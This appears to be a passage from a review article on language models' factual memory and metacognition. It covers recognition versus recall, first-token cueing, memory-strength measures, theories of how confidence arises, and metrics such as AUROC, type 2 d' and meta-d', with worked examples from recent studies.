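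With thinking, the difference between GPT-5's direct and reversed recall shrank from 9 points to 2. A model that can write before answering could list several Scottish bands and check the bassist of each, which again requires only the forward link from band to bassist. To separate the possibilities, researchers could train a model on invented facts in one order only, then test whether a brief cue, such as the band's first letter, lets it answer in reverse.

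### Recognition before recall

With invented facts, researchers can also control how often each one appears in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made up 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, two sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 series.

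During training they tested recall by asking for the cure, and recognition by asking whether a named substance was the cure. Half of the recognition score came from accepting the right substance and half from rejecting a wrong one:

recognition accuracy = ½ (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

In all eight models, recognition developed before recall. At some points in training, a model recognised facts at a rate well above chance but could produce almost none of them. This gap between recognition and recall closed with further training in most models, but it persisted throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. Developers usually monitor the training loss, a measure of prediction error, but it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

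Guessing explains only part of the gap. A model that guesses scores 50% on this recognition test and almost 0% on the recall test, but recognition scores well above 50% show real learning. The most likely reason recognition comes first is that it requires less information. A model that has learned only that the cure starts with "Hoi" can accept Hoibalbali and reject most other names, but it can't write out the full name. A single memory that gradually gets stronger could therefore produce the same order as two separate abilities.

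Davidson and colleagues then continued training on unrelated facts, and the models' recall of the invented ones collapsed. Recognition fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and after longer initial training. The different chance levels make the two scores harder to compare. If recognition falls from 95% to 70%, it loses more than half of its advantage over guessing, proportionally as much as a fall in recall from 95% to 42%. The results for the invented facts are mainly curves, and a fair comparison would rescale both scores to show how much of the initial advantage over guessing remains.

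In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence and trained the models further. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer and hardly ever the old one, but in the recognition test they still accepted both. This pattern, for facts stored in the weights, differs from the one for prompts that listed successive values of a key, where the models gave outdated values instead of the latest one.

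Accepting both answers is not always a mistake, because a disease can have two cures and no training sentence contained the claim that the old answer was wrong. It would be a mistake for a fact with only one correct answer, such as who currently holds an office. A model asked to confirm an outdated fact of that kind may say yes, even though it would give the current answer if asked for it.

### Recognition in deployed models

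Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Recognition was generally better than recall for events with moderate coverage, and both were good for recent and widely reported ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time, which gives a d' of about 2.0.

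Guessing would account for much of this difference. If GPT 5.4 could recognise only the 50% of scores that it could produce, and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its recognition accuracy would be 75%. Its actual accuracy was 84%. The other 9 points could reflect scores that the model had stored but could not recall, or altered scores that looked implausible for a basketball game.

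More thinking effort did not noticeably improve recall in these models, which seems to contradict the Wikipedia results. But Davidson and colleagues compared different amounts of thinking, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. A model may also find more useful cues for a bassist than for the closing price of a stock index on a particular day.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the effect of updates by asking models about the weekly Billboard song chart. Models were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given rank if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The chart doesn't strictly test updating, because last week's ranking remains true of last week. The songs from adjacent weeks are more like the re-paired foils in the fan experiments, because they did hold that rank, just not in the week asked about.

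### The first token as a cue

When people have a word on the tip of the tongue, they are sure they know it but can't produce it. They can often say what it means or which letter it starts with. Psychologists have found that hearing the word's first sound often brings it back. One explanation is that the person has retrieved the word's meaning, but the connection from the meaning to its sound is too weak.

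Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, applied the idea to 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. When a model answered a question wrongly, they started its reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. If the question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, the model might get "P" and have to complete "Paris". They excluded single-token answers from their main results, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

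On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, made 4,628 errors on 12,253 questions, and the cue corrected 46% of them. For more than half of these corrections, the first token of the answer was enough. The cue also made 5.5% of the model's correct answers wrong.

A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model. A plausible wrong token also lowered it in two Llama models, by 7 to 15 points. These controls rule out the possibility that any fixed beginning helps, but they don't show that the model had stored the answer, because the right token is also a clue. Someone who has never learned where the 1900 Olympics took place might well guess Paris from the letter "P".

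Some of the results suggest such guessing. Longer first tokens, which reveal more of the answer, helped more, and the cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. But if the cue worked only by giving the answer away, it should have worked best when only one answer in the data began with it, and it did not.

The main control, run on four of the models, used pairs of questions with answers of the same type, such as two people or two places. Sok and colleagues gave the model the first token of each question's own answer and, in a separate run, the first token of its partner's answer. A question about the 1900 Olympics might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in the other. They chose pairs in which the model's probabilities for the two tokens were within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. They also used only questions for which the correct first token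 was outside the tokens that make up the top 95% of the model's probability. Each token was correct for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that always leads to a confident continuation could not bias the result.

The models followed right and wrong starts about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 74% of the questions after a right start and for 78% after a wrong one. But the models tended to continue more confidently after a right start. Average entropy was lower (token probabilities were more concentrated) than after a wrong start in 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

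So the right start fits something the model has stored, beyond the type of answer and how common the start is, but this may be less than the fact itself. If a question mentions a Russian composer, a model may continue "Tch" more confidently than the start of a French name, even if it hasn't stored who wrote the piece. A stricter control would take the wrong start from another Russian composer's name. Sok and colleagues partly did this with Llama 3.1 8B by matching narrower types of answer, such as cities with cities. The model then continued the right start more confidently in 69% of pairs, instead of 72%.

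Sok and colleagues also compared cueing with reasoning. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat one correct attempt as evidence that the fact is encoded and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without letting models think first, and required most of the answers to be correct. One success in 16 could be a lucky guess, especially in models not trained to think before answering. The overlap shows that the two methods help with many of the same questions, which may be the easier ones.

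The models resembled people with a word on the tip of the tongue in how they responded to the cue, but not in their state before it. A person in that state knows that the word is missing and usually says so, whereas the models gave a wrong answer. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B continued from each of 36 possible first characters, and the researchers kept the continuation that the model scored highest. This helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the right one. The right start beat an arbitrary competitor of equal probability, but seldom the error that the model was already inclined to make.

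### Looking for the answer in the activations

All of these tests infer what a model has stored from what it writes. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look there for an answer that the model fails to give. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) did this for the names of 200 objects in three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each model read a description of an object and had to supply its name. When it failed, it had to pick the right description of the object from four. The paper focuses on the objects that a model couldn't name but matched to the right description, of which there were between 33 and 65 per model.

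One measurement ranked the object's name and ten other names by how similar the activations after each name were to those after the description. In the middle layers of the network, the right name was usually at or near the top. The rankings did not differ significantly between objects the model had failed to name and comparable objects it had named. Another measurement copied activations from the description into a prompt without a description, and recorded how much this raised the probability of the name. The probability rose even for objects the model had failed to name, but by less than for the comparable objects. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name is reduced but not absent when naming fails.

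The evidence is modest. Copying the activations for a whole description is close to giving the model the description itself, so it is almost guaranteed to make the name somewhat more probable. A different method of reading the name from the activations did little better than chance. The comparisons between failed and successful naming use only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model. Cárdenas Piepereit is the only author, and AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. He planned to test whether the first letter of the name would help, which would have connected the activations to the cueing results, but did not run that experiment.

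In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) provide earlier evidence of hidden knowledge. As Sok and colleagues describe it, they measured knowledge by how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. They found questions for which a model ranked the correct answer first but did not produce it even in a large number of attempts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out such facts, without any need to look inside the model. Either way, agreement among repeated answers would be a poor measure of how firmly the model holds these facts, since the correct answer is never among them.

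## Memory strength and two accounts of confidence

To find out whether a model's confidence follows the strength of its memory for a fact, a researcher has to measure that strength. There are at least five ways to do so, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose a town's website has 4,000 pages, each ending with the line "Harrow Mill, twinned with Saint-Aubin". The table gives invented results for a model whose training data contained the fact only on that website.

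| Measure | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Count the training documents that contain the fact | 4,000 |
| Probability of the right answer | Ask for Harrow Mill's twin town and read the probability of "Saint-Aubin" | .15 |
| Success across phrasings | Test the fact in ten wordings, including the website's | 1 of 10 |
| Resistance to later training | Train the model on other text, then have it complete the website's line again | Still correct |
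| Speed of relearning | Train the model on the question and its answer until it gets the question right | 3 steps, compared with 40 for a new fact |

If this model's stated confidence in the twin town is 20%, that fits the low probability and the failures across phrasings, but not the 4,000 exposures, the resistance to later training or the fast relearning. The claim that confidence tracks memory strength is therefore several claims, one for each measure of strength. A researcher can test each claim using stated confidence, or using token probability if the measure of strength isn't itself a token probability.

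Each measure has a weakness. Exposure is a likely cause of memory strength rather than the strength itself, and outsiders can count it only when developers publish the training text. Resistance depends on the later training as well as on the fact. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B new trivia answers and then trained it to judge which questions it could answer. Afterwards it got 73.5% of questions exactly right in one run, but 8.6% in a run with double the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. Some of that loss may not be forgetting, since the second round of training taught the model to answer yes or no.

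In 1992 the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguished storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. A childhood telephone number can have high storage strength and low retrieval strength after decades without use, while a hotel room number has the opposite during the stay. In the Bjorks' theory, what a person can recall now depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength affects recall indirectly, by slowing forgetting and speeding up relearning.

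For a model, the closest measures of retrieval strength are the probability it gives the right answer and how often it succeeds when the question is rephrased. The closest measures of storage strength are how well the fact survives later training and how quickly the model relearns it. On these measures, the twin town has high storage strength and low retrieval strength. The parallel isn't exact, because storage strength never falls in the Bjorks' theory, whereas further training can overwrite a model's weights.

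People's confidence often follows retrieval strength when it should follow storage strength. In three experiments, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) asked people to predict what they would later recall. The material that was easiest to retrieve at first was harder to recall later, but the predictions followed the initial ease, so they were badly wrong. A model would have the same weakness if its confidence followed only the current accessibility of its answer.

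### Exposure, accuracy and confidence

The first large studies of exposure measured accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more of these documents, and the evidence was causal as well as correlational. Famous subjects dominated existing question sets, so Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), built a set called PopQA from facts of 16 kinds, drawn at random from the public database Wikidata. They also found that models did better on popular subjects.

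Later researchers used OLMo, a series of models with publicly available training text and versions saved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that even early in training, OLMo recalled facts more reliably if they appeared often in the training text, and that this link between frequency and recall grew stronger as training continued.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) relates how often facts appear in training text to how models process them internally. For relations such as a country's largest city, the researchers tested whether a simple linear formula captured the model's computation well enough to change its answer in an intended way. Success correlated at .82 with how often the subject and answer appear together in the training text, compared with .66 for the subject's frequency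 alone and .59 for the answer's. The smaller OLMo model needed far more joint appearances than the larger one to reach a near-perfect score, so the same number of exposures can produce different memory strengths in different models.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied models' confidence rather than their accuracy. They asked GPT-3.5 and five open models who directed certain films and who performed certain songs, and they asked three of the six where certain basketball players were born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They couldn't see the training text, so they used Wikipedia instead. They estimated the popularity of a person or place from the number of language editions with a page on it, and the model's exposure to the question's subject and the model's answer together from the number of pages that mention both.

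For films, confidence correlated with this joint count at .42 to .60 in the open models and at .17 in GPT-3.5, after controlling for the popularity of the film and the answer. Part of this link is unsurprising because the joint count is almost a test of correctness. Wikipedia's page on a film names the director and seldom names people who had nothing to do with it. A rule based on the joint count alone sorted the film answers into right and wrong with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for a rule based on the model's confidence.

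The wrong answers are better evidence, since correctness can't explain differences in confidence among them. Confidence in these answers also rose with the joint count, with correlations of .18 to .50 for films and .14 to .66 for songs. So a model that mistakes a film's producer for its director tends to be more confident if the producer's name often appears with the title. For birthplaces, the correlations were between −.10 and .04, perhaps because a player and a city are rarely mentioned on the same page.

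Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but this depends on the question. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace. When it got a director wrong, the median person it named had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the true director.

The results are correlational, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, and they concern token probability rather than stated confidence. Token probability is also higher for more common words, whatever fact they belong to. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a model that doesn't have to write from left to right, had an average confidence of .68 for the rarest group of tokens and .88 for the most common. A model may therefore give a famous city a higher probability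 than a village partly because it has seen the city's name more often.

### How people judge what they know

Researchers disagree about where people's confidence comes from, and the dispute suggests what to test in models. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, studied people who could not recall an answer but felt they knew it. Participants tried to answer questions such as which planet is the largest. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgments predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise.

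Hart regarded the feeling of knowing as a fairly accurate indicator of what is in memory. This fits a direct-access account, in which people sense the stored trace of a fact even when they can't recall the fact. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) note that Hart's procedure became standard for this research.

The rival account is that people infer what they know from cues. One cue is how familiar the question is. In experiments by Lynne Reder in the 1980s, people who had recently read some of a question's words were more likely to think they could answer it, but no more likely to be right. Another cue is how much information, correct or not, comes to mind when a person searches for the answer.

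Koriat (1995) tested this second cue by sorting general-knowledge questions by how often they bring any answer to mind and how often that answer is right. "What is the capital of Australia?" brings an answer to mind easily, but for many people that answer is Sydney rather than Canberra. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that readily brought answers to mind, regardless of whether people later recognised the correct one. This feeling predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly right, but its correlation with recognition was zero or negative when they were mostly wrong.

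Koriat's account also explains Hart's result. If most of what comes to mind is right, people who rely on it will usually judge their memory correctly, so they will seem to have direct access to their memory. Researchers can tell the two accounts apart only by asking misleading questions, for which what comes to mind is often wrong.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found a similar difference between kinds of error. People's feeling of knowing predicted their later memory performance when they had left a question blank, but not when they had guessed wrongly. After wrong guesses, a stronger feeling of knowing sometimes went with worse performance. This difference matters for language models because they usually give a wrong answer where a person might give none.

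### Questions that separate the accounts

For a model, "direct access" would mean that its confidence depends on whether the right fact is in its weights. Three kinds of question can distinguish this from inference:

- **A familiar topic with an unknown detail.** The model has read a great deal about Charles Dickens but has never learned the name of his dentist.
- **An obscure topic with a known detail.** The model has read little about the band Love and Money but knows its bassist.
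- **A fluent wrong answer.** The model hasn't learned who directed a film, but the producer's name comes readily because it often appears with the title.

The accounts predict the following levels of confidence.

| Question | Direct access | Familiarity of the question | How much comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's dentist | Low | High | High, if facts about Dickens count |
| Love and Money's bassist | High | Low | High, if the name comes readily |
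| The film's director | Low | Depends on the film | High |

The bassist question separates direct access from familiarity, but not from how much comes to mind. Asking the model whether it knows the name before asking for the name doesn't guarantee that the judgment comes before retrieval, because the network may already have computed the name by the time it says yes.

The film question separates these two accounts better if the training text doesn't call the producer the director. If it does, the model may have stored the false claim as a fact, and direct access to what is in the weights would then produce high confidence too.

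The cueing experiment by Sok and colleagues suggests that token probabilities do reflect some information about the right answer, though seldom enough to make it more probable than the model's own wrong answer.

### Learning to predict one's own mistakes

A model's confidence may also come from training on its own successes and failures. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answers. A model got two points for a right answer and a "yes", none for a wrong answer and a "yes", and one for a "no", whether its answer was right or wrong. Training favoured changes to the weights that raised the score. Under these rules, a model can't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance.

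Such training could teach a model to detect what it has stored, or only to recognize which kinds of question it tends to get right. In the second case, a model that had learned that it often fails on minor personal details would be unsure about the dentist in the Dickens question, as direct access predicts, without checking its memory for that fact. Park and colleagues used invented facts to test whether familiar wording explained their results.

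Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a model's correctness can be predicted from the question alone. They gave each question to a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations or probabilities. Its AUROC was between .67 and .83 on six question sets, where chance is .5. AUROC here is the probability that the classifier gave a randomly chosen question Llama got right a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong.

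The classifier did best on a set where Llama's accuracy differed sharply between subjects. When it was tested on subjects absent from its training data, its AUROC fell from .83 to .58. The AUROC of a classifier that used Llama's own activations also fell, from .89 to .70, so both classifiers had evidently relied on the subject of the question.

Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the activation score to estimate what the model's own state contributes. This difference rose from about .06 in the original test to .13 in a harder test with new subjects. But the question-only score was .83 in the original test and .58 in the harder one, so the original test left less room for improvement. The activations closed about 35% of the remaining distance to a perfect score in the original test and about 30% in the harder one. They added information in both tests, but whether their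 contribution increased depends on the scale used.

In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) made the same comparison in people, testing students' own feelings of knowing against two outside predictors: the average feeling of knowing in a group and the general difficulty of each question. Some of the students took a relearning test, which can reveal a memory that a person failed to recall. The equivalent for models would be to compare a model's confidence with other models' confidence and with the difficulty of the question. The model's confidence would be a sign that it has information about its own memory only if that confidence predicted its performance better than both.

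### Changing the cues

Fu and colleagues came closest to varying the familiarity of a question separately from knowledge of the answer. They used a version of Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer trivia questions, and computed this score from its probabilities of "yes" and "no":

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They then put short texts in front of 1,460 questions and measured J and accuracy. They removed any text that contained the right answer.

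| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | .60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | .18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | .67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | .30 | 43.6% |
| True related sentences | .68 | 51.0% |
| False related sentences | .77 | 39.7% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the difference of .49 between related and unrelated words. Most of this difference comes from the unrelated words, which lowered the score by .42 even though accuracy rose slightly. These words may have made the question seem less familiar, but the model may also have learned to say no when a prompt looked odd. The related words raised the score by .075 and accuracy by .070. They seem to have helped the model answer, so its higher confidence was reasonable.

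The results with false related sentences are stronger evidence for inference from cues. These sentences raised the score by .17 while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The model became more confident when it had more material on the topic, even though the added material was wrong. The direct-access account, in which confidence comes from access to the fact in the weights, does not predict this. However, the cue here was in the prompt, whereas the misleading association in the film example is in the weights.

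To study associations in the weights, Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which every answer was wrong. J averaged .41 when the most common wrong answer made up less than a fifth of the sample, and .81 when it made up more than four fifths. The model was more confident when the same wrong answer kept coming up, much as Koriat found in people. However, the overall correlation was only .24, and just 31 questions were in the highest group.

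Both experiments used a model with special training, and Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on a version without it, so it is unclear whether the training created this sensitivity to cues or the model already had it. Some of the consistent wrong answers may instead have been right but missing from the answer key, and others may have been false claims that the model learned from its training text. To tell these apart, researchers could check the answers by hand and then search the training text of an open model such as OLMo for each false claim. If confidence were just as high for consistent errors that never appear there, learned false claims would be a less likely explanation.

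## Measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Confidence that a model infers from cues, such as how familiar a question looks, can still be useful if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers now test this in language models with measures that psychologists developed, because simpler statistics can make confidence look excellent even when it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

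### Calibration, sensitivity and bias

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions. Each gets six right and four wrong, but they report different levels of confidence.

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for all | 90% for all | +33 points | 39 points | 1.0 |
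| B | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 | 0 | .5 |
| C | 90% for three, 30% for three | 90% for two, 30% for two | 0 | 30 points | .5 |

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

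Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A is badly calibrated but has perfect sensitivity, because all of its right answers have higher confidence than all of its wrong ones. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 60% in every answer, so a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

Bias is a general tendency to be too sure or not sure enough. Model C has no bias on average only because its overconfidence in half of its answers cancels out its underconfidence in the other half.

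A developer could correct Model A's confidence ratings with a program that replaces 95% with 100% and 90% with 0%. No relabelling would give Model B any sensitivity, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

To calculate AUROC, a researcher compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence. A tie counts as half. If the right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and the wrong ones 70% and 50%, the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is .83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. In results that Steyvers and Peters present, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of .778 on multiple-choice questions even though it was overconfident.

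Training can also improve calibration much more than sensitivity. Park and colleagues applied a published method of calibration training to Qwen2.5 3B, which cut its calibration error from 73 points to 2 but raised its AUROC only from .60 to .64. The starting error is puzzling, because the model was right 36% of the time, so even complete confidence in every answer would give an error of only 64 points. An error of 73 points would require more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, which conflicts with an AUROC above .5. The two statistics may come from different confidence scores, so the comparison is only a rough illustration.

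### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues took their trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They used separate prompts to ask the model for the answer and to ask whether it knew the answer, so the yes or no could not simply confirm an answer already in the prompt. The yes or no is therefore closer to a feeling of knowing than to confidence in a particular answer.

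They scored these reports with type 2 d'. Psychologists call a judgment about the world type 1 and a judgment about one's own answer type 2. A hit is now a "yes, I know" for a question that the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "yes" for one that it answers wrongly:

type 2 d' = z(share of "yes" on right answers) − z(share of "yes" on wrong answers)

A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, however accurate its answers are.

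Park and colleagues don't report the two shares directly, but their results are enough to calculate them. Let a be the model's accuracy, y the share of all questions to which it says yes, and f the share of those yeses that go with wrong answers. Then

share of "yes" on right answers = y(1 − f) / a

share of "yes" on wrong answers = yf / (1 − a)

For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a is .9268, y is .9634 and f is .0672, so the shares are .9634 × .9328 / .9268 = .970 and .9634 × .0672 / .0732 = .884. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a is .9319, y is .8220 and f is .0435, so the shares are .8220 × .9565 / .9319 = .844 and .8220 × .0435 / .0681 = .525. Both models date from late 2025, so these results describe an earlier generation of models.

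| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on right answers | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| "Yes" on wrong answers | 88.4% | 52.5% |
| Type 2 d' | 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68 | 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95 |
| Report agrees with correctness | 90.7% | 81.9% |
| Wrong answers with a "no", per 1,000 questions | 8 of 73 | 32 of 68 |
| Right answers with a "no", per 1,000 questions | 28 of 927 | 146 of 932 |

Claude's reports separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than Gemini's do, although Gemini's agree with its performance more often. Gemini's agreement is higher mainly because it answers yes to nearly everything and is nearly always right. Answering yes to every question would have raised its agreement to 92.7%.

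Whether this makes Claude's reports more useful depends on the purpose. They flag nearly half of its errors, against about one in nine for Gemini, but they also cast doubt on five times as many right answers. Someone checking drug doses might accept those extra doubts, while someone playing a quiz might not. Both models also make few errors on these questions, so the second share in each calculation is based on far fewer answers than the first.

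Agreement can mislead in the other direction when a model is often wrong, because the model can score well by mostly saying no. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with R-Tuning, a method that teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. Agreement rose from 60% to 78%, but accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, so always saying no would have given 79% agreement. Type 2 d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning that the trained model was somewhat more likely to say yes when it was wrong than when it was right.

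### Why sensitivity depends on accuracy

Type 2 d' and AUROC correct for a general tendency to say yes, but not for the difficulty of the task. Suppose someone has to decide which of two kinds of signal appeared, using evidence that is positive on average for one and negative for the other. She answers according to the sign of the evidence and reports high confidence whenever it is more than one standard deviation from zero. She therefore uses all of the evidence, except for what is lost by reducing it to two levels of confidence.

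| Type 1 d' | Accuracy | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Type 2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 1.30 |

Her type 2 d' doubles on the easier task, although she judges her answers the same way. With stronger evidence, wrong answers come mostly from signals close to zero, so they are easier to recognise as doubtful. A model with better type 2 scores may therefore just be better at the task.

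Psychologists correct for this with meta-d', which is the type 1 d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the respondent gave. Dividing it by the respondent's actual d' gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

M = meta-d' / d'

M is 1 in both rows of the table. If someone has a d' of 2 but a meta-d' of 1.5, M is .75, and her confidence reflects less evidence than her answers do.

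*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials, and the other two had 10,000 each.

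M ranged from about .65 to .90, so confidence was informative but always below the ideal. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, M did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, rising and falling with d'. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between AUROC and d' was .9. DeepSeek's judgments of positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral's judgments of speech and writing, but a lower M, so DeepSeek's apparent advantage came from doing an easier task.

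Like d', the correction assumes that the evidence follows normal curves, usually of equal width. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work also questions whether M is fully independent of task performance and bias. More importantly for memory research, the correction requires a choice between two alternatives. A question such as "Who was Love and Money's bassist?" doesn't offer that choice, so researchers can't calculate an ordinary d' for it. They can still calculate type 2 d', but they should compare models with similar accuracy, or the same model before and after a change that doesn't affect accuracy.

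### Training a model to report what it knows

Each question's score depends on two separate runs of the model, so Park and colleagues trained small open models with an evolution strategy, which needs only a score for each version of the model, not a way to correct a particular output.

In each of 750 rounds, the program made 32 copies of the model and added a different pattern of random noise to the weights of each one. Every copy answered 256 questions and reported which ones it knew. The program then changed the original weights according to

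new weights = old weights + α × average of (F × ε)

where ε is a copy's noise pattern, F is its score relative to the other copies, and α sets the size of the step. Noise patterns that produced above-average scores pull the weights towards themselves, and patterns with below-average scores push them away.

| Model | Type 2 d' before | Type 2 d' after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
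| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The smallest Qwen model provides the clearest evidence, because its accuracy hardly changed. The same derivation as for Gemini and Claude shows that training reduced its false claims of knowledge, from 50% of its wrong answers to 23%. It still said yes for 58% of its right answers, the same share as before training.

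Part of this improvement came from making better use of information the model already had. Park and colleagues also computed AUROC from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the untrained 1.5B model reached .67. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed normal curves of equal width, that would correspond to a d' of about 0.63, three times the d' of its printed answers. Training raised the AUROC to .75, equivalent to a d' of about 0.96, which is close to the d' of the trained model's printed answers.

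The 3B model had the highest type 2 d', and Park and colleagues describe it as surpassing Claude and GPT-5.2. But it answered about half of the questions correctly, while the commercial models answered 85% to 93%. Separating easy questions from very hard ones is a different task from finding a few errors among mostly right answers, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model monitors itself better.

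Other training methods helped less. The 1.5B model reached 0.40 when Park and colleagues trained it directly on examples of the correct yes or no, and 0.70 with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.93 with the evolution strategy. When they restored all the old weights except the 10% that had changed most, the model still reached 0.75. These weights were spread throughout the network, so the result does not identify a separate part that monitors memory.

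The gains carried over to three other sets of factual questions, on which the 1.5B model's type 2 d' rose from 0.19–0.39 to 0.66–1.12. It rose less on questions in Chinese (from 0.08 to 0.29) and on school science questions (from 0.08 to 0.22). The models also improved when a single prompt allowed them to reply "I don't know" instead of answering, a format that the training never used. The models therefore probably learned more than a habit specific to TriviaQA. But Park and colleagues did not compare the reports with predictions based on the question alone, and such predictions can also separate right answers from wrong ones on many question sets.

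Park and colleagues also tested the model on fictional facts, to rule out familiarity with the subject. They trained the 1.5B model on half of the question–answer pairs in FictionalQA, a set about invented events, and its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then gave it the metacognitive training, using only TriviaQA. Type 2 d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. They conclude that the metacognitive training connected the model's reports to its new knowledge.

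The invented events rule out familiarity from the model's original training, but not from the new lessons. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the test included both the half of the questions used in the lessons and the half left out. If so, the model could have answered yes to questions with familiar wording, whether or not it could recall the answers. A better test would show the model all of the questions equally often but teach it the answers to only half.

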